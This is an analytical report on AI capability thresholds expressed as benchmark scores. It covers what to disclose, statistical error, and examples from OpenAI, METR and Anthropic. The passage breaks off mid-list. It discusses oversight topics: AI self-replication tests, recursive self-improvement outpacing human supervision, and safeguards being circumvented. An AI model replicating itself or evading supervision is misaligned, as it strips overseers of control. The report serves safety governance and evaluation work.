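# Publishing an AI capability threshold as one benchmark score, or keeping it secret

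## What a published numeric threshold says and what it can leave out

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a government promises to treat an AI model differently, for instance by reviewing it, adding safeguards or delaying its release. AI companies began publishing safety policies built around such thresholds in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had a safety policy, nine of them with capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of these companies describe the dangerous ability in words, but a threshold can also be a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Anyone can compare a model's score with a public number. But the number means little without some facts about the test, and an owner may keep those facts, or the number itself, secret.

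Here is a threshold of the numeric sort, invented for illustration:

> A model that solves at least 17.5% of benchmark B, the rate of model M, is reviewed before release.

The sentence contains a benchmark (B), a score (the share of B's tasks that a model solves), a threshold value (17.5%), a comparison point (model M) and a consequence (review before release). It omits the test conditions, which it should include.

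A benchmark's name doesn't fully specify the test, because the same benchmark can be given in different formats. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, cites OpenAI's report on its o3 model, for which OpenAI had changed the biology benchmark ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open-ended questions. Such a change can completely alter what crossing a threshold shows. If every question on B had four options, blind guessing would score about 25%, so a model could cross the 17.5% threshold without knowing any of the answers. Reaching 17.5% on open-ended questions might take real skill.

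The invented threshold includes a comparison point because a reader can learn almost nothing from a percentage alone. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) says that a score usually has no inherent meaning and makes sense mainly next to the scores of other models. So the reader needs to know what M can do. "17.5%" would mean something different if M had been on the market for a year without incident than if it had frightened its own developer.

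The consequence is unclear because "reviewed" could mean an afternoon's meeting or three months with outside experts. The sentence also doesn't cover a model that the company makes heavy use of internally but never releases.

The missing test conditions matter most. They include the exact version of the model, the number of attempts it gets at each task, its computing budget, and the harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Together with the prompts, these make up the elicitation, the effort to draw out everything the model can do. Two honest testers with different harnesses could put the same model on opposite sides of 17.5%. The conditions also include whether safeguards are on, because a model that refuses dangerous questions will score badly on a test made of them. McCaslin and colleagues warn that reporting only results with safeguards on makes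 a model look less dangerous than it would be once somebody finds a way around them.

### Computing power, capability and expected harm

A benchmark score measures capability. Lawmakers and developers have also put numbers on the computing power used to train a model and on the harm it might cause. The three are easy to confuse because all of them are called "thresholds".

A threshold on computing power is based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its at 10^26. A developer can calculate the count by multiplying the operations in each pass through the network by the number of passes. The developer can also multiply the chips' combined speed by the share of that speed in actual use and by the training time, as Bas explains in *Operationalising the definition of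 highly capable AI*. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 35% of their maximum, reach 10^25 in about 33 days. This kind of threshold is appealing because the developer can forecast the count before training starts, and an auditor can check it against budgets and logs without testing the model.

A count of training operations doesn't measure ability. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model above 10^25 operations is only *presumed* to have "high impact capabilities". The European Commission can also decide to classify a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it must amend the thresholds when technology makes that necessary. Amendments will probably be needed. Bas, writing while the EU was still negotiating the Act, cited an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for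 a given level of language performance every 5 to 13 months. At that pace, models below a fixed threshold become more capable every year. California's definition addresses a different gap by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run.

Capability thresholds, the kind this report is about, concern what a model can do when tested. That is closer to the danger, since a model helps an attacker only through what it can do. But a capability test is still a stand-in for risk, because it doesn't measure how many people want to misuse a model, how competent they are or how well society has prepared. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that risk also depends on these factors.

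Koessler and colleagues use the term "risk thresholds" for limits on expected harm, which combines likelihood and severity. Other industries have had such thresholds for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear industry treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. An AI version might cap how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of cybercriminals causing a stated amount of damage. Nobody can yet estimate that chance reliably. The Frontier Model Forum's industry brief, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), acknowledges that AI has no history comparable to the long records of failures that aviation regulators use.

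SB 53 puts numbers on the severity of a catastrophic risk but not on its likelihood. Its definition, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers a "foreseeable and material" risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars in property damage.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using computing power as a first filter, capability as the main trigger for safeguards, and expected harm as the basis for setting the capability threshold. An owner would decide how much risk is tolerable, trace how a model could cause harm, and work back to the level of capability at which the risk becomes too large. This seems right, and a weakness of the invented threshold is that nothing in it connects 17.5% to any amount of harm. The owner may have worked back from a tolerable risk, or may have used M's score because it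 was available.

### Five things an owner can publish or withhold

"Is the threshold public?" sounds like a yes-or-no question, but an owner has at least five separate things to disclose or keep back.

1. The benchmark's name. With it an outsider can see what sort of ability worries the owner, and can look up other models' scores if the benchmark is in general use.
2. The benchmark's items, meaning the tasks and their answers. With these an outsider can judge whether the tasks have anything to do with real harm, and can rerun the test. Publication also lets the items drift into the training data of later models, which is called contamination.
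3. The test conditions. Without them nobody outside can reproduce a score or tell whether the tester made a serious effort.
4. The threshold value.
5. A model's result on the test.

Full publication means publishing all five items. A threshold is unpublished if its owner chooses to keep item 4 private without being legally required to, whether or not the other four are public. A threshold is classified if a government's secrecy law covers item 4, and the secrecy can extend to the other items. The US order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) classifies the whole benchmarking process but allows officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate".

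A developer can also publish only part of each of the five. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to publish one example item and the total number of items, rather than the full set. They also ask for the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation techniques, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. For the threshold value, they ask whether the report states which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the dangerous capability. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, they suggest that the developer give it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

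California law requires a large developer to publish how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds", which it could do without giving any numbers. The developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe the redactions and the reasons for them, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

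The five aren't fully independent, though. If an owner withholds its threshold value but publishes every model's result and whether the model was reviewed, outsiders can estimate the value. For example, if a model at 14% went straight to release and a model at 19% went to review, the threshold is above 14% and no higher than 19%, and each further release can narrow that range. An owner who wants to keep the value secret for long therefore has to be vague about results as well. Conversely, publishing the value without the test conditions looks transparent but lets outsiders check very little.

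### A score is an estimate

Suppose the owner does publish everything, and a new model solves 35 of the 200 tasks on benchmark B. That is exactly 17.5%, so the model goes to review. But B's makers could have written other tasks to test the same skill, and a different 200 would have given a somewhat different score. Miller treats the tasks as a random draw from a larger, unseen pool. The owner wants to know the model's success rate over that pool, and the score is an estimate of it.

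The usual measure of how far off the estimate may be is the standard error. For a success rate *p* on *n* independent tasks, each scored right or wrong, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.175 and *n* = 200, the standard error is √(0.175 × 0.825 / 200), or about 2.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 12% to 23%. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*, halving it requires four times as many tasks. Reducing it to one percentage point would require more than 1,400 tasks.

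Many benchmarks for advanced abilities are much smaller than that, and the formula begins to fail at those sizes. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known success rates and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. With 100 tasks, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. The failure is clearest for scores near zero, where an owner would look for the first signs of a dangerous ability. If a model solves 0 of 20 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the model's inability were certain. For the same result, the Wilson interval, an older method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend along with Bayesian ones, runs from 0% to about 16%, nearly up to the invented threshold.

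The score is even less certain if the tasks are related. If B's 200 tasks were 20 scenarios with ten questions each, a model that misread one scenario might get all ten questions wrong, so the test would provide less information than 200 unrelated tasks. Miller found that allowing for such clusters tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark. Asking the model each question several times and averaging the results helps a bit, because it reduces the luck in individual answers, but it doesn't affect the luck in which questions are on the test.

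M's score of 17.5% is also an estimate. If both models took the same kind of 200-task test and the errors were unrelated, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 3.8 points. Comparing the models question by question on the same tasks usually reduces this error, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Even so, small gaps between models often can't be distinguished from chance. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software tool for this kind of analysis, reanalysed a public ranking of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant.

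### Missing a dangerous model, flagging a harmless one

A threshold can fail by letting a dangerous model through or by stopping a harmless one. Chance alone can cause either error when a model's true success rate is near the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 20% on tasks like B's should go to review under the owner's rule, but on a single run of 200 independent tasks it will score below 17.5% about one time in six. A model with a true rate of 15% will score 17.5% or more on such a run a little under one time in five. Using more tasks would make both errors less likely.

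Adding more tasks would not fix errors that come from measuring the wrong thing or measuring it badly. Weak elicitation lowers every score, so dangerous models can pass however long the test is. A benchmark of textbook questions may flag a model that can answer them but is no use to an attacker. False alarms can also come from thresholds that are too strict. According to Koessler and colleagues, this can happen because companies that set capability thresholds tend to ask whether an ability *could* lead to disaster but not how likely that is.

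Thresholds on computing power have the same two problems in a cruder form. The Frontier Model Forum notes that they can miss small models with harmful abilities and overload evaluators with large models that have only benign ones. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared three thresholds relative to the frontier models of that time. A threshold of 10^24 operations, below the frontier, was the most cautious choice but risked needless regulatory burdens. At 10^25, the frontier itself, models might already have dangerous capabilities. A threshold of 10^26 would apply only to models whose new abilities were hard to predict.

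Moving a benchmark threshold has the same effect. Lowering it from 17.5% to 12% would catch more of the dangerous models and send more harmless ones to review. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the consequence stated at the end of the sentence. If review takes a week, a false alarm delays a harmless model by a week, and the owner can accept a low threshold. If crossing the threshold meant that the model could never be released, 12% would be very hard to defend.

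## Numeric thresholds published so far

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to development, with one score as the main measure. It published its own models' results on that measure but no threshold value. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has written a template policy that includes benchmarks and comparison scores but leaves the threshold values for each developer to fill in. Anthropic publishes detailed results without stating which result would have crossed its threshold. The US government was still keeping its framework for testing frontier models confidential in September 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

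### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In an essay on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* notes that he didn't specify the first limit or when it might take effect. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's CEO and president, took up the proposal in a statement on 30 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ". They want the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on whether developers can monitor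 their models.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model works through a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every possible next token. To calculate log-perplexity, a tester takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities over all *N* tokens:

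−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(token *i* | the tokens before it).

A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0, so lower is better.

OpenAI's test text is a fixed snapshot of company code, held out from training. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI associates scores below 0.80 with sharp gains in cybersecurity and mathematics. At about 0.76, its models began consistently solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% at a score of 0.76.

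These differences in score are small for such large changes in ability. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are 0.08 apart, and another 0.15 separates GPT-4 from models that solve open problems. Anyone setting a limit in these units would have to choose it to the second decimal place, and the choice between 0.74 and 0.70 might decide whether companies could train another generation of models.

Perplexity avoids some problems with ordinary benchmarks. The tester only reads off probabilities, so there are no prompts, tools or repeated attempts to argue about, and a model can't lower its score by refusing to answer. A long text also gives far more data than a benchmark of 200 tasks, so random error is much smaller. Pachocki himself argues that top models had largely saturated the usual benchmarks by the time of GPT-4.

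However, the measure doesn't use elicitation, so it leaves out any ability that elicitation would add. Developers train a base model to predict text and then train it further, for example to reason at length before answering. As Hindustan Times notes, perplexity may miss large gains from that later training. Two companies could therefore have base models with the same score and finished products with very different abilities, including the ability to help an attacker. Google DeepMind researchers also objected that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

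Microsoft's AI chief objected that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, PYMNTS reports. One reason is that companies split text into tokens differently, and the score is an average per token. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, so that the negative log probabilities add up to 800 for both. If the first model splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the second splits it into 1,100, they score 0.80 and 0.73. Under a limit of 0.75, the second company would have to stop while the first could carry on. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but it wouldn't correct for differences in training data. A model trained on more code would probably do better on a test made of code, even if it was no more dangerous overall.

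OpenAI has supplied a measure that still needs work and the scores of its own past models as possible comparison points. Pachocki wants an industry standard to specify the first limit and what developers must achieve before going past it, so both are still undecided. Outsiders can't check the 0.76 without the code OpenAI used, and no other company's figures are available. Pachocki acknowledges that the published scores show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands.

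### METR's template

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for developers whose models are well behind the leading ones. Under it, they would start with cheap benchmarks and test a model thoroughly only if it does well enough on them to be a possible concern.

Under the draft, a developer treats its model as safe from a catastrophic-risk standpoint if the model scores below the threshold on every benchmark in two tables and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. The first table covers general ability, and METR wants its threshold values to be "conservatively below the state-of-the-art of early 2024". The second covers abilities related to weapons, hacking and AI research, with values well below the scores of human experts and named models. METR left a blank for each value and put these scores next to the blanks:

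| Ability | Benchmark | METR's comparison scores |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | MMLU | o1 91.8%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.3%, GPT-4o 85.7% |
| Question answering | SimpleQA | o1 42.6%, GPT-4o 39.0%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%, o1-mini 7.6% |
| Mathematics | MATH | GPT-4o 76.6%, Grok 2 76.1% |
| Programming | HumanEval | GPT-4o 91.0% |
| Weapons | ProtocolQA (multiple choice) | human expert 79%, o1-preview 73.1%, GPT-4o 57.4% |
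| Weapons | BioLP-Bench | average expert 38.4%, o1 33%, GPT-4o 20% |
| Hacking | eyeballvul | Claude 3 Opus 14.1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.1% |
| AI research | LiveCodeBench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

The benchmarks are only examples, and a developer can swap them for others.

If a model reaches the threshold on any one benchmark, the developer has to test it thoroughly for dangerous capabilities and match its safeguards and security to what it finds. This rule will produce some false alarms. If a harmless model had an independent 5% chance of crossing each of the eight thresholds by luck, it would cross at least one about a third of the time. METR accepts this and describes the thresholds as erring on the side of safety. That seems reasonable when a false alarm means some extra testing for a small developer.

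A developer filling in the blanks would have to check when the comparison models came out, because several date from after early 2024. The version of GPT-4o has 13 May 2024 in its name, and OpenAI released o1 later that year. A developer that set its thresholds just below o1's scores would therefore break METR's rule about early 2024. The thresholds would also depend heavily on which model the developer chose. On SimpleQA, o1 scored 42.6% and the smaller o1-mini scored 7.6%.

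METR lists some test conditions. The two models' ProtocolQA scores are based on the most common answer in 32 attempts, while the BioLP-Bench scores are based on a single attempt. Some scores, including o1-preview's on ProtocolQA, may be too low because the models were tested with safeguards on, so a threshold set below those scores could be more cautious than it looks.

The template also requires developers to forecast how much computing power their models would need to reach the thresholds. They must share these forecasts with an outside auditor every few months and publish their benchmark scores whenever they release a model. The forecasts give developers time to prepare, which they wouldn't have if they tested only finished models.

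For the dangerous capabilities themselves, METR suggests describing each one in words and publishing two kinds of number with it, rather than relying on a single score. The first is a score below which the developer is confident that a model lacks the capability. The second is the developer's best estimate of how a model with the capability would score. If those numbers were 20% and 60%, the benchmark couldn't show whether a model scoring 40% had the capability, and the developer would need other evidence.

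Magic, a maker of AI coding tools covered in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, used a public coding benchmark as the trigger for fuller testing in its 2024 policy.

### Anthropic's numbers

An early version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety policy, also had a numeric trigger. The trigger was success on 50% of a set of tasks that tested whether a model could copy itself and adapt without human help. A task counted if the model managed it 10% of the time. One critic took this to be the policy's threshold, or at least its safety margin, and complained that Anthropic's test report treated it as only a warning line. Anthropic's side replied that the difference was one of terminology. The company also replaced the tasks, which it called placeholders, and later acknowledged that the policy was ambiguous about whether replacing them required an amendment.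 The number was clear, but people still disagreed about what followed from reaching it and whether the tasks could change.

Anthropic now also publishes a much broader number, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI built the original index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale of general capability. This makes it possible to compare models that are years apart, even when newer ones have saturated the older benchmarks. The index assumes that a model's expected score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve. In its usual form, the curve is

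expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *d*))),

where *C* is the model's general capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how steeply scores rise. Analysts choose the values that best fit the scores they have. Take an invented benchmark with *d* = 150 and *a* = 0.1. A model at 140 on the index should score about 27%, a model at 150 should score 50%, and a model at 160 should score about 73%.

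Epoch AI calls a value on this index "an abstract number" on its own, and provides the curves so that people can translate it into benchmark scores. People would need this translation to know what a model at a threshold of 160 can do, and they would still learn only about its general ability. A model could cross the threshold by improving at mathematics without improving at biology or hacking.

Anthropic's version adds benchmarks that the company hasn't published. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz quotes the system card (the developer's report on a model and its risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls the method "reproducible from public benchmark scores" but acknowledges that its own figures differ from those calculated from public scores. Outsiders can therefore use the method to calculate their own index and see whether its trend looks similar, but they can't reproduce Anthropic's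 figure, inspect the hidden benchmarks or tell how much those benchmarks changed the result. Mythos Preview wasn't public either, so outsiders couldn't run their own tests to get the missing scores.

Anthropic used the index to look for signs that AI progress was speeding up. It divided the growth rate after a turning point by the rate before it and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where it placed the turning point. Few benchmarks were hard enough for Mythos Preview, which made its position on the index more uncertain. If a policy had set a threshold at a ratio of 2, Anthropic could have found the model above or below it, depending on which turning point it chose.

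Anthropic then had to decide whether AI had caused the faster progress. Based on interviews with the people involved, it attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers. Anthropic said these interviews were its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive. It gave external reviewers more detail. The index could show a jump, but interpreting it depended on a judgement that the public couldn't check.

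Commentators also disagreed about whether to compare Mythos Preview with Anthropic's earlier models or with the whole industry, a choice that could make the same score count as an acceleration or as catching up. According to Mowshowitz, the writer Ramez Naam put Anthropic's figures on Epoch's scale and found that Mythos Preview was above the trend for Anthropic's models but not for the industry. On this reading, Anthropic had been behind OpenAI and had narrowly overtaken it. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether that analysis was meaningful. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's earlier models are the right comparison, because the index had consistently underrated Claude models and Mythos Preview probably has the same weaknesses.

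Anthropic's current scaling policy lists capability thresholds in a table, alongside the safeguards it plans and those it recommends for the whole industry. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, shows how the company applies one of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which expert teams worked with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't crossed its second biology threshold.

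Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. The question is fair because if the next model raises the 15 days to 25 and the best feasibility score to 5, readers will know it's more capable but not whether Anthropic should treat it differently.

He thinks Anthropic was wrong to decide that the model hadn't crossed a threshold for AI autonomy. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. A numeric threshold would have made it clear what the two sides were arguing about, though METR's estimate would still have been uncertain.

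### Thresholds in words

OpenAI's perplexity proposal is separate from the "High" and "Critical" levels in its existing safety policy, which describe dangerous abilities in words. Such thresholds can describe the harm itself and don't go out of date when models saturate a benchmark, but somebody has to judge whether the test results fit the description. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes both setting thresholds and evaluating models against them as challenging in cybersecurity.

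Some threshold descriptions contain a number that isn't a benchmark score. In 2025 Google tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cut their cost or resources by an order of magnitude (about tenfold). Google reported that the model had passed the company's "early warning alert threshold" (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*). "Tenfold" is more precise than "significant", but no benchmark measures an attacker's costs directly, so a tester still has to use a score on hacking tasks to estimate the money and labour saved.

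On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced a policy with the opposite combination, an exact consequence and a vague trigger. The company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can supervise them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also wants speed limits of this kind in law, and recommends waits of 60 to 90 days.

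The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* says the rule applies to any model that "advances the frontier", and complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the company follows it. A model that beats its predecessor on nine benchmarks but does worse on a tenth may or may not advance the frontier. The company would have to decide, knowing that it would lose two weeks if it said yes.

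*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a somewhat more specific threshold. A model family would have to wait if any version of it was "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete its wait, so the comparison point changes each time a model completes its wait. Models below a separate minimum level of ability would be exempt, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. But the proposal doesn't quantify "substantially", and without a number the penalty would be difficult to enforce.

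### The assessment of twelve frameworks

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). To assess how much such policies commit companies to, they scored twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The researchers gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

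Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its best-performing peer on every criterion would have scored 54%. These scores are low, but the standard came from industries with decades of practice. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involved subjective judgement and that they assessed whether a policy contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it.

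Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies often defined thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and gave no measurable condition. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the whole industry. The researchers conclude that these vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

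The twelve policies' scores don't show how many of them contain a numeric capability threshold. A policy could include a benchmark score and still do badly on risk tolerance if nothing connected that benchmark score to an amount of harm, as with the invented 17.5%.

Stelling and colleagues want companies to set thresholds in pairs. One measures risk, for which a company might use a capability score, and the other measures how well the safeguards work. If a model reaches the first, the company must meet the second or pause. xAI's policy sets numeric safeguard thresholds, which limit how often a model may answer restricted queries. A low answer rate is good evidence that the model refuses when it should, but not that it lacks the ability, so xAI's limit can't serve as a capability threshold. A company with only a capability threshold knows when to act but not how much protection is enough.

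Vague wording may also protect a company legally. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A regulator would struggle to prove that a company broke a promise to respond "as appropriate". It would have a much easier case against a company that promised to review every model scoring at least 17.5% on a named test, then released one that scored 25% without a review.

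## Choosing the benchmark and setting the number

An owner who wants the number to be connected to harm has to first name the harm, then find the ability that currently limits it, choose tasks that measure that ability, and set the number last.

### From the harm to the tasks

"AI-enabled hacking" is too broad a harm to test for. A more usable version might be a criminal gang with no elite hackers taking over a large company's network. The gang would have to find a weakness in the company's software, write code that exploits it, move from the first machine to others, and steal or lock the data. The owner would ask security experts which of these steps stops such gangs today. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls such a step a "bottleneck" and describes tests of whether a model removes it.

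The choice of benchmark depends heavily on which step the experts identify as the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that Claude Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits, but that earlier models were already very good at finding weaknesses. If the bottleneck is finding weaknesses, a threshold based on that skill might now flag almost every leading model. If it is building exploits, ExploitBench would be a sensible choice. It gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine and scores how far the model gets towards running arbitrary code.

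One benchmark is enough only if every route to the harm requires the ability it measures. Irregular, a company that builds hacking tests for AI models, writes in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* that attackers can usually carry out a threat through several combinations of abilities, and that a model is dangerous if it has any one of them. If the gang could also get in with stolen passwords, a model might help it a lot despite scoring badly on ExploitBench. The owner would then need a second benchmark or a broader test. The Frontier Model Forum adds that attackers might combine two models, each of which fails the test alone.

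In cybersecurity, a test can resemble a real attack, because code that breaks a test copy of a program should also break the same version elsewhere. In biology, most benchmarks test what a model can write, while the harm would also require laboratory work. Whether a model passes can also depend on which written test is used, as Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview show. Anthropic reports that the model scored 57.4% on a test of virology questions with images, on which human experts averaged 22.1%. Anthropic also had biologists with PhDs use the model to write a full protocol for producing a known virus. Graders checked the protocols for 18 errors, any one of which would guarantee failure. The biologists made 4.3 of these errors on average, and Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would be difficult to carry out.

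The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly found that models have far surpassed its experts, who scored 38% on written biology questions, but it calls knowledge alone "far from sufficient" to match the laboratory support that PhD researchers give. An attacker would also need a laboratory and dangerous materials. For this reason, Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) recommends using the usual biology threshold mainly to decide on further assessment or safeguards. The Forum also thinks a single test is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed the threshold. A written biology benchmark is therefore more useful for ruling out danger than for establishing it.

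### What the benchmark needs

A benchmark should predict the harm, have room above current scores, give repeatable results and contain few faulty tasks.

The benchmark should predict how well a model would do in a real attack. The Frontier Model Forum admits that developers often don't check properly whether a benchmark measures what they want it to. One way to check is to run several models on both the benchmark and a realistic simulation of the attack. If the models that do better on the benchmark don't do better in the simulation, the owner should choose another benchmark. Some simulations aren't realistic enough for this. AISI's "cyber ranges" are simulated company networks that a model has to take over, but they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

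**Headroom.** Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, became too easy to show the difference in hacking ability between Claude Opus 4.6 and the later Mythos Preview. Anthropic used 35 of the puzzles, and Mythos Preview solved every one in all ten attempts. Opus 4.6 also scored 100%, according to *Section 3*, a web summary of Anthropic's cyber results. Yet Opus 4.6 had turned bugs in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so very reliably.

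AISI's hacking tasks are also nearly too easy to measure what models can do. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so for five. Both models were limited to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The cap allows comparisons between models over time, but the results understate what an attacker who used more tokens could do. An owner who uses a cap to make a benchmark hard enough again should lower the threshold to allow for this.

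METR applies the same idea to software tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. An owner could write a 40-hour threshold into a policy, but nobody could use those tasks to tell reliably whether a model had reached it.

Owners should expect models to approach the top score quickly. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) reports a security firm co-founder's claim that the firm's AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. A saturated benchmark can still be used to clear weak models, since a model that fails half of Cybench is well behind the leaders, but it can't support a threshold for the next generation.

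**Repeatability.** In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speedup with eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard harness and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. The choice of harness therefore determined whether the model fell short of the eight-hour mark or went well past the 40-hour mark.

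**Faulty tasks.** If some tasks are impossible, the maximum score is below 100%. ExploitGym tests whether models can exploit 898 real vulnerabilities, but its makers told Epoch AI that only about 60–70% of them allow the required kind of attack. If the true figure is 65%, a model that scores 50% has solved 77% of the solvable tasks. An owner who didn't know this might think the model could still score much higher. The owner should have experts check the tasks before setting the number, although some faults will only be found later.

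### One benchmark or a composite index

Even two good hacking benchmarks can rank the same models differently. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on two of them in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. On CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 led 70.5% to 65.6%, a gap that could be chance. Only Mythos Preview would cross a 50% threshold on ExploitBench, but both models would cross the same threshold on CTF-Archive.

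A composite index depends less on any one test. CAISI's index and the Epoch Capabilities Index both draw on item response theory, which researchers developed for human exams. It estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students together. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It uses the S-shaped formula behind Epoch's index, but for single tasks and with the same steepness for all of them, so a model's odds of solving a task depend only on the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty. The calculation goes like this:

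1. The analyst makes a grid of models and tasks and marks each answer right or wrong. Some cells can stay empty, because models don't all have to take the same tests.
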